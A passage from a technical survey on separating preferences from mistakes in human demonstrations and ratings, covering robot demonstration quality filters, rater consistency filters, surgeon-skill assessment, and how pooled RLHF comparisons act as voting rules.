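A preference can also look random because the recordings leave something out. Someone who slows down only when the recipient is seated is consistent, but if the robot doesn't record whether the recipient is seated, that person seems to switch between fast and slow for no reason.

### Random choices and risk

Experimental economists have made the opposite mistake of treating random errors as preferences. Several studies had suggested that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) tested whether careless choices could explain this relation.

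Suppose an experiment offers ten choices between a safe option and a gamble, and someone's taste for risk would lead them to choose the safe option three times. If they pick at random in a fifth of the choices, they will choose it 3.4 times on average and look slightly more cautious than they are. If the experimenter changes the payoffs so that the same taste leads to seven safe choices, random picking lowers the average to 6.6, and the person looks slightly bolder than they are. Random picking moves the average towards five, so whether a careless person seems cautious or bold depends on the payoffs the experimenter chose.

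Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of the general Danish population choice tasks in which random choices produced different biases. With these tasks, they produced both negative and positive correlations between risk aversion and cognitive ability. In the working-paper version, also called *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Tyran and colleagues, 2013), they report no significant relation once the statistical model allowed people to differ in how randomly they chose. They conclude that cognitive ability is related to random decision making rather than to risk preferences.

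The same design could help with robots. If the robot's controls start at a slow speed, an operator who doesn't bother to change the setting will look just like one who means to be gentle. If the researchers start the controls at a fast speed instead, the careless operator will move fast and the gentle one will turn the speed down, so the researchers can tell them apart.

Economists also judge the quality of a person's decisions by whether their choices are consistent with one another, as Choi and colleagues did in 2014. This test doesn't require asking the same question twice or comparing people with the majority. If someone prefers a fast hand-over to a medium one, the medium one to a slow one, and the slow one to the fast one, no ranking of the three speeds can explain their answers.

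The check works poorly with only a few options. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between each pair of three speeds will produce a consistent ranking 75% of the time. With six speeds, which make 15 pairs, this falls to 2.2%. A person who prefers slow hand-overs passes easily, which is an advantage over a score based on agreement, but a person who misreads the scale and reverses every answer also passes. Someone who prefers slow hand-overs for glass and fast ones for plastic may fail if the researchers mix the objects and ignore the difference.

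### Letting people say they don't mind

Researchers can tell indifference from random preference by adding a "no preference" option. In the 80–20 example, this would show whether a fifth of the people prefer slow hand-overs or nobody does. The option alone doesn't show whether people would make the same choice again, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend combining it with repeats.

Repeating questions that include the extra option also shows whether some people regularly have no preference and whether they lean towards one side when they do choose. A program could then distinguish a lasting lack of preference from an occasional lapse.

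A single extra button still doesn't distinguish people who find the options equally good from those who can't compare them or refuse to answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons would reveal how common ties and incomparable options are. Even then, a tired person might choose "no preference" to finish sooner despite having one, and someone who feels obliged to be helpful might invent a preference.

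Without the extra option, the analysis also depends on how indifferent people make their forced choices. Saravanan and colleagues assume that indifferent people pick each option equally often. If these people tend to pick whichever option comes first, by an unknown amount, the answers don't determine even the average preference.

The option is harder to give to demonstrators than to annotators, because someone who hands over a cup has to do it at some speed. Researchers could ask demonstrators afterwards whether the speed mattered to them.

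### Asking for reasons

Asking people why they acted as they did can reveal mistakes that having them repeat the task would not. Kraus and Kroll describe a task in which annotators identify comments that express an opinion about religion. One example comment expresses pity for some men and ends with "Bless them!" They expect annotators to disagree about it because people have different ideas of what counts as religious speech. One annotator might explain that the phrase is a prayer, another that it is just an expression, and a third that they thought the task was to find any mention of religion. The third has misunderstood the instructions, even if they would give the same label every time.

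The main weakness of asking demonstrators for their reasons is that people don't always know or report them accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. They also describe an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer. Similarly, a demonstrator asked "Why were you so slow?" may apologise for a speed they chose on purpose.

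Asking people for their reasons also can't reveal a mistake they believe is correct. The novice who lets go of a cup too early may sincerely say this is the right way to hand it over, so a researcher has to look at what happens to the cup.

### Measuring the result

Outcomes can reveal consistent mistakes because they don't depend on how many people act the same way or how sincerely those people explain their actions. They are harder to use as evidence when people disagree about which outcomes matter.

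Suppose a fast hand-over takes two seconds and spills the drink 2% of the time, while a slow one takes four seconds and spills it 0.5% of the time. The fast demonstrators look twice as good if we count hand-overs per minute, but the slow ones look four times as good if we count spills per hand-over. To combine the two measures, someone has to decide how many seconds a spill is worth. The slow hand-over is better only if each spill counts as more than about 133 extra seconds.

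The two groups disagree about that number. A cleaner who has to wipe up every spill might set it at ten minutes, while a waiter with forty thirsty customers might set it at one. More data would improve the estimates of the times and spill rates, but it wouldn't determine which group is right.

Counting only completed hand-overs avoids this choice, but it misses any clumsiness that doesn't stop the cup from arriving.

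### Labelling some recordings by quality

*Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calls estimating expertise without outside quality labels "inherently ill-posed", meaning that the recordings don't contain enough information to give a single answer. The paper points out that behaviour varies between equally good demonstrators and even between one person's attempts, so neither the amount of variation nor closeness to an expert is enough to measure skill. Its method, L2D, learns to recognise good work from recordings that people have already graded.

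L2D cuts each recording into short segments and notes how far into the task each moment is, since the same movement can be good at one stage and bad at another. It then trains a network to turn each segment into a short list of numbers, so that segments of the same grade get similar lists and segments of different grades get different ones. Some parts of the task reveal little about quality. For example, every recording of the Square task ends with the nut going onto the rod, so the network learns to give these final segments similar lists whatever their grade.

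A second network learns to give a higher score to the better of two segments. L2D then fits a bell curve to the scores for each grade. It assigns each segment of an ungraded recording to the most probable grade and counts how many are good. The robot then trains on the recordings with the largest shares of good segments.

Kuhar and colleagues tested L2D on the same Square recordings that Beliaev and colleagues had used. L2D learned from 150 graded recordings and had to find the good ones among the other 150, which were ungraded. In one test, all six operators appeared in both halves. In the other, the ungraded half came entirely from new operators. The robot learned by the same form of behavioural cloning each time, so the success rates depend on which recordings it received.

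| How the recordings were chosen | Success, same operators | Success, new operators |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 44% | 20% |
| ILEED | 54% | not tested |
| L2D | 66% | 44% |
| Only those graded good | 66% | 46% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the robot learned from 100 recordings in the first test and 50 in the second. Within the first test, L2D's lead over ILEED supports the view that outside labels add information. It doesn't show that L2D is better at estimating skill from behaviour, since ILEED is designed to work without grades.

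The test with the same operators was also easier than it looks. Each operator had a single grade, so a program could grade a recording correctly just by identifying who made it. L2D found 43 of the 50 good recordings, but it could have done this partly by learning the personal habits of the two good operators.

The test with new operators rules out that shortcut. Of the 50 recordings that L2D chose, 39 were good, compared with 18 for random selection. Whatever distinguished the first good operator from the weaker ones also helped identify another. But each half contained only one operator from each grade, so the result depends on three new people. It can't show how L2D would treat a good operator whose style resembled a bad one's.

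Kuhar and colleagues also collected new recordings with a physical robot. For cube stacking, 97% of the recordings that L2D chose were of high quality, compared with 33% for random selection. The robot then succeeded in eight of ten trials, compared with five after random selection, but with so few trials the difference could easily be luck. For lifting an object, L2D's selections were only slightly better than random ones, at 45% compared with 33%, though the robot's success rate rose from 30% to 53%.

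L2D gave low scores to segments in which the arm jittered or waved about. Few people would want a robot to do either, so a grader's taste probably matters little here, but it would matter a great deal for the hand-overs. If the grader prefers speed and marks every slow hand-over as bad, L2D will learn to discard slow hand-overs from new demonstrators too. Another hundred labels from the same grader would only increase its confidence in those low scores.

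Adding a grader who preferred gentleness would reveal the problem, because the two graders would give opposite grades to the same recordings. They could then grade only faults that both recognise, such as dropping the cup, and leave speed out of the score. Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clear distinction between good and bad demonstrations, and that a demonstrator's style can blur it.

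## What quality filters do to real demonstrations and ratings

Grading recordings by hand takes time and depends on the grader's tastes, so some robotics teams score each recording with a formula instead. A filter then drops the worst-scoring recordings, and the robot learns from the rest. Experiments with real operators show which recordings such filters keep and how well the robot works afterwards. The researchers did not record what the operators preferred, so the experiments can't show how often a filter drops someone's recordings because of a preference. The best clue to how often this happens is what each score measures.

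### A smoothness score that mostly measures time

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) proposed a score based on power spectral density (PSD). A Fourier transform splits the path of the robot's hand into slow swings and fast wobbles, and the PSD gives the strength of each. The score is the sum of these strengths, and a higher score counts as worse. Sojib and colleagues expected jittery movements to score higher because they contain more fast wobble. Scoring 300 recordings takes about ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for two rival methods.

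In October 2026, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, showed that this total has a much simpler meaning. A standard result about Fourier transforms, Parseval's identity, turns the sum over all frequencies into

score = T² × (average squared distance of the hand from the origin)

where T is the number of moments in the recording. The wobbles have dropped out. Shuffling the positions of a smooth movement into a random order would leave its score exactly the same. The average squared distance also hardly varies, because the arm works in the same area each time. The score therefore grows roughly with the square of the duration. On Square, the task with the nut and the rod, the ranking by PSD and the ranking by length have a correlation of 0.999.

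Taking 1.5 times as long multiplies the score by 2.25. A four-second hand-over scores four times as badly as a two-second one, however smoothly the person moves. If eight of ten demonstrators take two seconds and the other two take four, a filter that drops the worst fifth of recordings will remove exactly the slow hand-overs.

Other measures of smoothness don't have this problem to the same degree. Xu and colleagues also ranked the Square recordings by jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes. That ranking had a correlation of −0.240 with the ranking by length, so a jerk filter would slightly favour the slower recordings. Some teams openly use duration as a measure of quality. Xu and colleagues mention WARP-RM, a project that sorts recordings of T-shirt folding into quality tiers by duration.

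### Five older adults and a microwave

Sojib and colleagues tested their score with five older adults at a retirement facility. The four who gave their ages were between 79 and 86. Each person practised for half an hour and then used a 3D mouse or a virtual-reality controller to steer a robot arm to open a microwave. Together they made 92 recordings.

The paper uses one of these recordings as its example of a non-expert movement and sets it beside an expert movement by one of the paper's authors. It describes non-expert demonstrations as "inadvertent, natural human errors" and lists long pauses among the signs. That description often fits someone using an unfamiliar controller. But a person who pauses to check that the door has room to swing gets the same penalty as someone who has lost track of the buttons, because both pauses add to T.

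The filter dropped the worst-scoring 40% of each participant's recordings. It didn't rank participants against each other, so nobody lost influence for being slower than others. Sojib and colleagues then used each person's remaining recordings to adjust a separate copy of a ready-made robot policy, and gave each copy 20 attempts.

| Participant | All recordings | Best 60% by PSD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 55% |
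| 2 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 35% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |
| Average | 15% | 38% |

The last two participants gained only one extra success each. Filtering with a rival score, which also kept 60% of the recordings, reached 27% on average. There was no comparison with a random 60%, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right recordings. Still, removing people's slowest attempts probably removed a lot of fumbling.

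Filtering by the score helped even more on simulated tasks with 15 non-expert operators. Keeping the highest-scoring half of their recordings raised success from 31% to 86% on one task and from 44% to 79% on Square. Having fewer recordings can't explain this, because another method that kept the same number did worse than training on all of them. On the Robomimic recordings of Square, where the operators were generally better, the filter changed little. Success rose from 87% to 90% when the robot worked from position measurements and fell from 87% to 85% when it worked from camera images.

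Using the same score to compare people would be riskier. If a team pooled the recordings of all five older adults and dropped the lowest-scoring 40%, most of the dropped recordings would come from whoever moved slowest, whatever their reason.

### What the shortest recordings contain

The experiments by Xu and colleagues are a stronger test because they compare each filter with a random selection of the same size. They used the 300 Robomimic recordings of Square, which come from three grades of operator. The table shows the robot's success rate after learning from different selections. The success rate after learning from all 300 was 79.7%.

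| Recordings kept | 75 of 300 | 150 of 300 | 225 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Lowest PSD | 66.0% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Lowest jerk | not tested | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Adding most variety | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

These results support filtering by length. Training on the shortest half of the recordings beat training on a random half by almost six points, and the difference remained significant after correcting for the study's many comparisons. Shorter recordings also tended to come from operators with higher grades. Of the 75 shortest, 60 came from the two best operators and three from the two worst. The filter that selected for variety instead kept 51 recordings from the worst operators and two from the best, and the robot did far worse than with a random selection. However, if the graders counted speed as part of skill,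 that would explain some of the agreement between length and grade.

But removing nearly all the weaker operators' recordings didn't help by itself. The 75 shortest recordings gave 63.0% and 75 random ones gave 62.5%, although a random selection would normally take about a third from the worst operators. Xu and colleagues also report that two versions of another variety filter kept the same number of recordings from each grade but gave 47.0% and 58.0%. The operators' grades therefore explain only part of what makes a selection useful.

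No filtered selection significantly beat the full data, though the best one reached 82.4%, and its margin of error allowed for a gain of about six points over using everything. Filtering helped most clearly here when a team could use only half the data and had to choose which half to keep.

Even that benefit is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. The PSD and length filters chose exactly the same 150 recordings, so only chance in training and testing can explain why the robot succeeded 76.0% of the time with one and 76.5% with the other. Yet the advantage over random selection counted as significant for the length filter but not for the PSD filter.

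The testing method mattered more than the choice of filter. Xu and colleagues first tested each robot policy 50 times at several points in its training and reported the best result. Measured this way, keeping only the shortest 225 recordings raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested only the final version of each policy, 200 times. With the same three training seeds (the starting values that make a training run repeatable), the full data gave 80.5% and the shortest 225 recordings gave 79.5%, so the gain disappeared. A success rate near 80% has a standard error of almost six points when it comes from 50 attempts, so reporting the best of several such results can easily produce a false gain.

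As with the gentle hand-overs, a slower way of placing the nut could disappear from the policy without changing any of these success rates.

### Harmful or merely unusual

A score can pick out recordings that look odd without finding the ones that harm the robot's performance. Two papers from June 2026, by the same author, tested this by deliberately spoiling good recordings. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) used a scripted program to carry an object to a goal in a simple simulator, then spoiled 40% of the recordings. In one version of the test, the faults included shaky movements and recordings that stopped early. In the other, the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object.

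Bedi measured how often each of seven scores ranked a good recording above a spoiled one, where guessing would give 50%. A method based on finding unusual patterns in the actions did so 97% of the time when the spoiled recording was shaky, but only 54% of the time when the arm dropped the object. A smoothness score did so 24% of the time when the arm dropped the object, so it ranked the spoiled recording higher about three times in four.

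The robot succeeded 63% of the time when it learned only from good recordings and 36% when it learned from all of them. With the smoothness filter it succeeded 27% of the time, though with three training runs the drop from 36% could be chance. Success rose to 48% with the most helpful score, which compared each recording's path with its closest neighbours.

Bedi explains that averaging over many recordings removes random wobbles but not an action that many of them repeat at the same point. A deliberate style also remains, so a score that became better at detecting consistent faults might also become better at detecting consistent preferences.

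Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, repeated the dropped-object test in a more realistic simulator, with 64 of 80 recordings spoiled. Several scores picked out the spoiled recordings perfectly, mostly because those recordings were longer. After dropping the bowl, the arm kept moving until the 500-step time limit, while the good recordings ended after about 325 steps. When Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, the score based on path length fell from 100% to 50%, and the search for unusual actions fell to 44%.

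Even after accounting for length, how well a detector found faults didn't predict the robot's success. The best detector ranked good recordings above spoiled ones 80% of the time, but the robot trained on its selection succeeded in only 13% of attempts. A weaker detector, at 64%, led to a success rate of 90%. Bedi reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between detection and success. The published figures for the seven scores give about +0.07, but either value indicates a negligible relation.

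The weaker detector relied on a set of recordings already known to be good, comparing each recording with that set's average. Most of this collection was spoiled, so comparing recordings with the collection's own average would have favoured the spoiled ones. Pan and colleagues needed an expert to identify the good group of recordings for the same reason.

The gains may not be this large on other robots. Each filter kept 60 of the 80 recordings, so even a perfect filter would have left 44 spoiled recordings beside the 16 good ones. Success still rose from 3% to 90%, which suggests that this policy was near a threshold where a modest change in the data makes a large difference. Both papers also use artificial faults, so neither can show how people who act differently on purpose would score.

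### What the robot can copy

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Demo-SCORE, a method that judges recordings by what happens when the robot imitates them. It trains a policy on a set of recordings that all show successful demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task with the policy from several stages of training, and each attempt is marked as a success or failure. A small network learns to predict from the arm's position whether an attempt will succeed. The network then scores the original recordings, and Demo-SCORE drops those that look too much like the robot's failures.

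When the task was to pick up a strawberry, the filter tended to drop recordings in which the arm came from above and keep those in which it came from the side. For a marker pen, it dropped recordings in which the gripper grasped the edge of the cap. Success rates on four real-robot tasks rose by 15 to 40 points, with 30 attempts per policy.

The people who reached for the strawberry from above did pick it up. The filter removed their recordings because this robot was bad at copying them, but how well a robot copies a recording measures neither the person's skill nor their preferences. A robot with a different gripper might do better from above.

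Demo-SCORE should treat a competent minority better than a length filter does, because it can keep slow movements that work. It also doesn't necessarily favor the most common strategy. In one simulated test, 400 of the 600 recordings came from a single scripted strategy and the other 200 from a skilled person. Across all the mixtures in that task, the filter removed between 16% and 67% of the recordings. The 67% would be consistent with removing all 400 scripted recordings.

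Demo-SCORE can still penalize a strategy for being rare. Chen, Lessing and colleagues note that a robot may fail at a strategy because it has too few examples of it. The two slow demonstrators supply only a fifth of the hand-overs. If the robot's slow hand-overs fail for this reason, Demo-SCORE will remove the slow recordings, when adding more might have solved the problem. Chen, Lessing and colleagues also warn that the method narrows the range of situations a policy learns from, and recommend it only for the last stage of training.

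### Removing inconsistent raters

People who rate text face similar filters. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which proposed checking whether annotators repeat their answers, used these ratings to test a filter that removes inconsistent people. It reports that the filter reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests.

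Some ratings really are unstable. In another collection that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same help.

Each person rated each request only once, so the score behind the 18.6% instead measures how consistently a person rated different requests on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They calculated how much a person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by how much they varied in random groups of that person's ratings. They treated a low ratio as consistent and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

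Suppose each theme contains equal numbers of mild and dangerous requests, and one person rates every mild request 20 and every dangerous one 80. Their ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random group, so their ratio is about 1. A second person, who rates everything about self-harm 90 and everything about privacy 20, has a ratio near 0. The ratios differ because the first person rates by danger and the second by topic, and both might give exactly the same ratings again a week later.

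In PluriHarms, careful raters also have good reason to give different scores to requests on the same theme. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose the final 150 requests from across this range.

The filter mostly removed the more permissive people. The half with the lower ratios rated the requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. Age, race, education, income, politics and the other traits in the data predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. Someone who checked the filter only for demographic balance would probably have approved it without noticing that it had shifted the balance of opinion about harm.

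The 18.6% may include verdicts that changed when the consistent raters were removed, as well as those that changed when the inconsistent raters were. In their more detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority's verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, the closest match to the published figure. Ghafouri and colleagues also report no comparison with a random half, which would have reversed some borderline verdicts by chance.

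The result shows that a consistency filter can change what counts as harmful, and it shows the direction of the change in these ratings. It doesn't show whether the people the filter removed were careless or had a more permissive view. Ivey and colleagues knew which of NUTMEG's simulated annotators were careless and which held a different view, but nobody knows this about these 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is also an open question whether such filtering improves a model trained on the ratings.

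### Surgeons on video

A system can underrate people even when it is trained on experts' judgments of skill, as Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) show in *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*. They examined SAIS, a system that used videos of robotic surgery to rate how well surgeons handled needles and drove them through tissue. They called a wrongly low rating "underskilling" and checked how often SAIS's low ratings were wrong.

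When SAIS rated needle driving at the hospital whose videos it had learned from, about 25% of its low ratings of experienced surgeons (those with more than 100 robotic operations) were wrong, compared with 15% for novices. At a hospital in Houston, the figures were 20% for experienced surgeons and 43% for novices. The pattern also changed with the task. For needle handling at the first hospital, low ratings were wrong slightly more often for novices than for experienced surgeons.

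These gaps don't necessarily mean that SAIS was less accurate for one group. Suppose a system gives low ratings to 80% of poor performances and high ratings to 80% of good ones. If half of a group's performances are poor, 20% of the group's low ratings will be wrong. If only a fifth are poor, half of the low ratings will be wrong. A group that performs better can therefore have a larger share of its low ratings be wrong, even when the system is equally accurate for everyone.

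Kiyasseh and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by also training SAIS on which moments of the videos human experts considered important. At the hospital where SAIS was trained, this improved the results for the worst-affected group by up to 32%. At the other hospitals it helped less, and in Houston it sometimes made the results worse. They suspected, but did not test, that this was because surgeons at different hospitals carry out the same step in different ways. If so, SAIS had learned one hospital's way of working and judged surgeons at the others by it.

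### Goals and skill in the same experiment

None of these studies varied real demonstrators' goals and skill independently. The operators in Robomimic differ in grade and perhaps in style, and the five older adults may have differed in caution as well as in control of the robot. Xu and colleagues say that comparing selections matched for skill or length would help separate the causes, but the operators' aims would still be unknown.

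Researchers could find out by setting the aims themselves. They could recruit practised and unpractised operators and ask each of them to hand over the cup quickly in some trials and gently in others. Suppose that being gentle makes a hand-over take 1.5 times as long, and that lack of practice does the same. Compared with a practised operator who moves quickly, the PSD scores would be roughly these:

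| | Asked to be quick | Asked to be gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | 1 | 2.25 |
| Unpractised | 2.25 | 5.1 |

A good measure of skill would vary between the rows but not between the columns. Under PSD, a practised person asked to be gentle would get the same score as an unpractised person trying to be quick.

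## Combining many people's conduct into one policy

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and now know why each of the ten people moves as they do. The two slow demonstrators are practised, move gently on purpose and can move fast when asked. All ten people are skilled, but the robot still needs a policy for the next person who wants a cup.

### Evidence and preferences

When ten people judge whether a cup's lid is loose, weighting each answer by the log-odds that the person is right makes the group more accurate. Even someone whose answer is overruled benefits, because they also want to know whether the lid is loose.

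How fast the robot should move is a matter of preference, so the weight on a person's answer sets how much their interests count, rather than reflecting how much they know. A person with a weight of zero has no say in the decision.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would act differently if they knew what the others know. Someone who moves slowly because she thinks the cup is full will speed up when she learns that it is empty. The two gentle demonstrators would carry on as before.

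Most tasks raise questions of both skill and preference. Estimating competence within each group of demonstrators can show whose grip the robot should copy when it hands an object over gently, but not how often it should be gentle.

### Payoffs for ten people

Suppose each of the eight values a fast hand-over at 1 and a gentle one at 0.6, while each of the two values a fast one at 0 and a gentle one at 1. The table shows the average value each person gets under different rules.

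| Rule | What the robot does | Each of the eight | Each of the two | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight for the two | Always fast | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Highest average | Always fast | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Copy the proportions | Fast 80% of the time | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Best for the worst-off group, one act only | Always gentle | 0.60 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Best for the worst-off group, mixing allowed | Fast 2/7 of the time | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
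| Adapt to each person | Whatever that person prefers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot behaves the same whether its designers give two of the ten people zero weight or choose the policy with the highest average score across all ten, but the scores they record differ. With zero weight, they average over only the other eight people and get a perfect score of 1. Averaging over all ten gives 0.8, which shows that the policy does not suit everyone.

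The two rules also give different results when more is at stake. If each of the two people valued a gentle hand-over at more than 1.6, perhaps because fast ones hurt their wrists, always being gentle would have the highest average. If those two people had zero weight, the result would stay the same however much they valued a gentle hand-over.

Behavioural cloning learns the 80–20 mixture when everyone records equally often. The robot then acts as if it drew one of ten names from a hat before each hand-over and did what that person likes. This is fair in the sense that everyone has the same chance of deciding, but the average falls slightly because the eight lose 0.64 in total and the two gain only 0.4.

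The next two rules depend only on the group that does worst. If the robot moves fast with probability p, each of the eight gets 0.6 + 0.4p and each of the two gets 1 − p. These are equal when p is 2/7, and everyone then gets 5/7. Any other p gives one group less than 5/7. In this example, mixing gives a better minimum and a better average than always being gentle.

Adapting to each person is best for everybody, and the robot doesn't have to be very good at it. A robot that guessed each person's preference correctly 62% of the time would do better on average than one that always moved fast.

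### What the payoffs assume

The table treats one person's 0.6 as comparable with another's, but people's choices don't show that it is. Suppose we add 1 to both values for each of the two people, making fast worth 1 and gentle worth 2. Their choices would stay the same under the usual models of choice, which depend only on the difference between two rewards. Fast still has the higher average. But if the robot must choose a single act, the rule that protects the worst-off group switches from gentle to fast, because a fast hand-over gives everyone at least 1 and a gentle one gives the eight only 0.6.

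*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this. It considers rules that score each option using only the rewards that different types of people get from it. If such a rule has to give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices, it must be a weighted sum of the rewards, possibly plus a constant. This rules out the simple form of protecting the worst-off group used above. Shirali and colleagues prefer an average that counts people equally and say that other weights need a strong justification, but they also call the choice of rule a social and policy question. For example, a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

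Measuring each group's shortfall from its own best option avoids the problem with constants. With a fast hand-over, the shortfall is 1 for each of the two people, and with a gentle one it is 0.4 for each of the eight. Adding a constant doesn't change these shortfalls, so minimising the largest one always favours the gentle hand-over. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, suggest a similar measure for evaluating language models, called minority regret, which compares what a minority gets with what it would get from a model trained for that group.

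Averaging has its own difficulty, because the result depends on how strongly people feel. In the usual model, a person picks the better of two options 88% of the time if the options' rewards differ by 2, and 73% of the time if they differ by 1. Suppose the two people actually gain 2 from a gentle hand-over but answer carelessly, with half the normal rationality coefficient. They will pick it 73% of the time, so a program that gives everyone the same coefficient will conclude that they gain only 1. Their careless answers therefore give their interests less weight, even though nobody gave them a skill score, and fast will have the highest average instead of gentle.

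The result can also depend on whether we average over people or over groups. Always moving fast averages 0.8 over people but 0.5 over groups, while always being gentle averages 0.68 over people and 0.8 over groups. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in language models trained on human comparisons. When annotators were grouped by level of education, groups that supplied few comparisons tended to have their preferences reflected less well. An average over all comparisons hid this, and averaging over groups makes it easier to see. It is less clear that groups should count equally when designers choose a policy, because splitting one group into two would then double its influence.

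### Pooled comparisons as a vote

An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the quantity a program minimises during training acts as a voting rule, whether or not the teams that pool everyone's comparisons into one reward think of themselves as choosing one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward learned by the standard method ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another option. A person's contribution to an option's score therefore depends on how many alternatives they like less, not on how much less they like them.

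One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

Pooling many people's judgments works well when the differences between them are random errors that affect all options alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned reward ranks options by their average value if the variation in people's judgments has the same distribution for every option. Pooling can fail when an option is much worse for some people than for others.

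The Borda count also depends on which other options people see. When people compare only fast and gentle hand-overs, fast wins 80% of the time. Suppose researchers add four ways of putting the cup on a table. The eight people who prefer fast hand-overs rank all four below both hand-overs, while the two who prefer gentle ones rank all four between gentle and fast. If everyone compares every pair, fast wins 40 of its 50 comparisons and gentle wins 42. The robot now learns to be gentle, although nobody has changed their mind about the two hand-overs.

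One of the eight could reverse this by falsely claiming to like the gentle hand-over least. It would then win only 38 comparisons, and the fast one would be ahead again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

Shirali and colleagues looked for similar effects in opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center. They estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions and calculated the Borda count for different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions, about a fifth, and the top answer for 136. These figures are calculated from a model of how people choose, so they don't measure how often the mix changes the result when a language model is actually trained.

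They also object that pooling can favour an option that no group strongly prefers. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have higher average rewards, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, winning just 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative. It is also debatable whether this is a fault. A medium summary gives every group a reward of 1, while either of the others gives two of the three groups no reward, so a rule that protects the worst-off group would also choose medium.

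### What anonymous data leave out

A team can't always tell from anonymous comparisons which option has the highest average reward. Suppose everyone always picks the hand-over they prefer, and 80% pick fast. The data are the same whether the other 20% gain 1 or 2 from a gentle hand-over, but fast has the higher average in the first case and gentle in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from such data, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who sometimes choose the option they like less.

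Shirali and colleagues link pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much the strength of preference varies between people, then correct the training for that variation. This brings the policy closer to the one with the highest average reward across people but doesn't guarantee reaching it.

The right policy becomes learnable if each type of person labels every pair of answers, but direct alignment methods may have to discard data to learn it. These methods train a language model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any such method guaranteed to eventually find the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The remaining pairs still contain the needed information, because a strong preference in one group affects which answer everyone happens to agree on.

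In a test with three simulated types of annotator, who liked long, short and medium texts, a reward trained on answers that all three types agreed on matched the true average in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling. Shirali and colleagues had to keep drawing answers for each pair until the types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators. They suggest instead learning a separate reward for each type, averaging the rewards and using the average to relabel the data.

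Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on data from real annotators whose aims were known to differ. Half of the comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset show which chatbot answer was more helpful, and the other half show which was less harmful. They compared rewards learned from each half and from both together, using prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward learned from the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the reward learned from the harmlessness data and 25.1% for the one learned from both.

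The annotators were following different instructions, so their disagreement is not evidence about their ability. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method learns a range of possible values for each answer, which is wide when annotators disagree. Ranking answers by the bottom of this range reduced how often one version preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making it worse at judging helpfulness. Ranking this way is much like protecting the worst-off group, because one group's strong objection can outweigh the other's approval.

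### Training for the worst-off group

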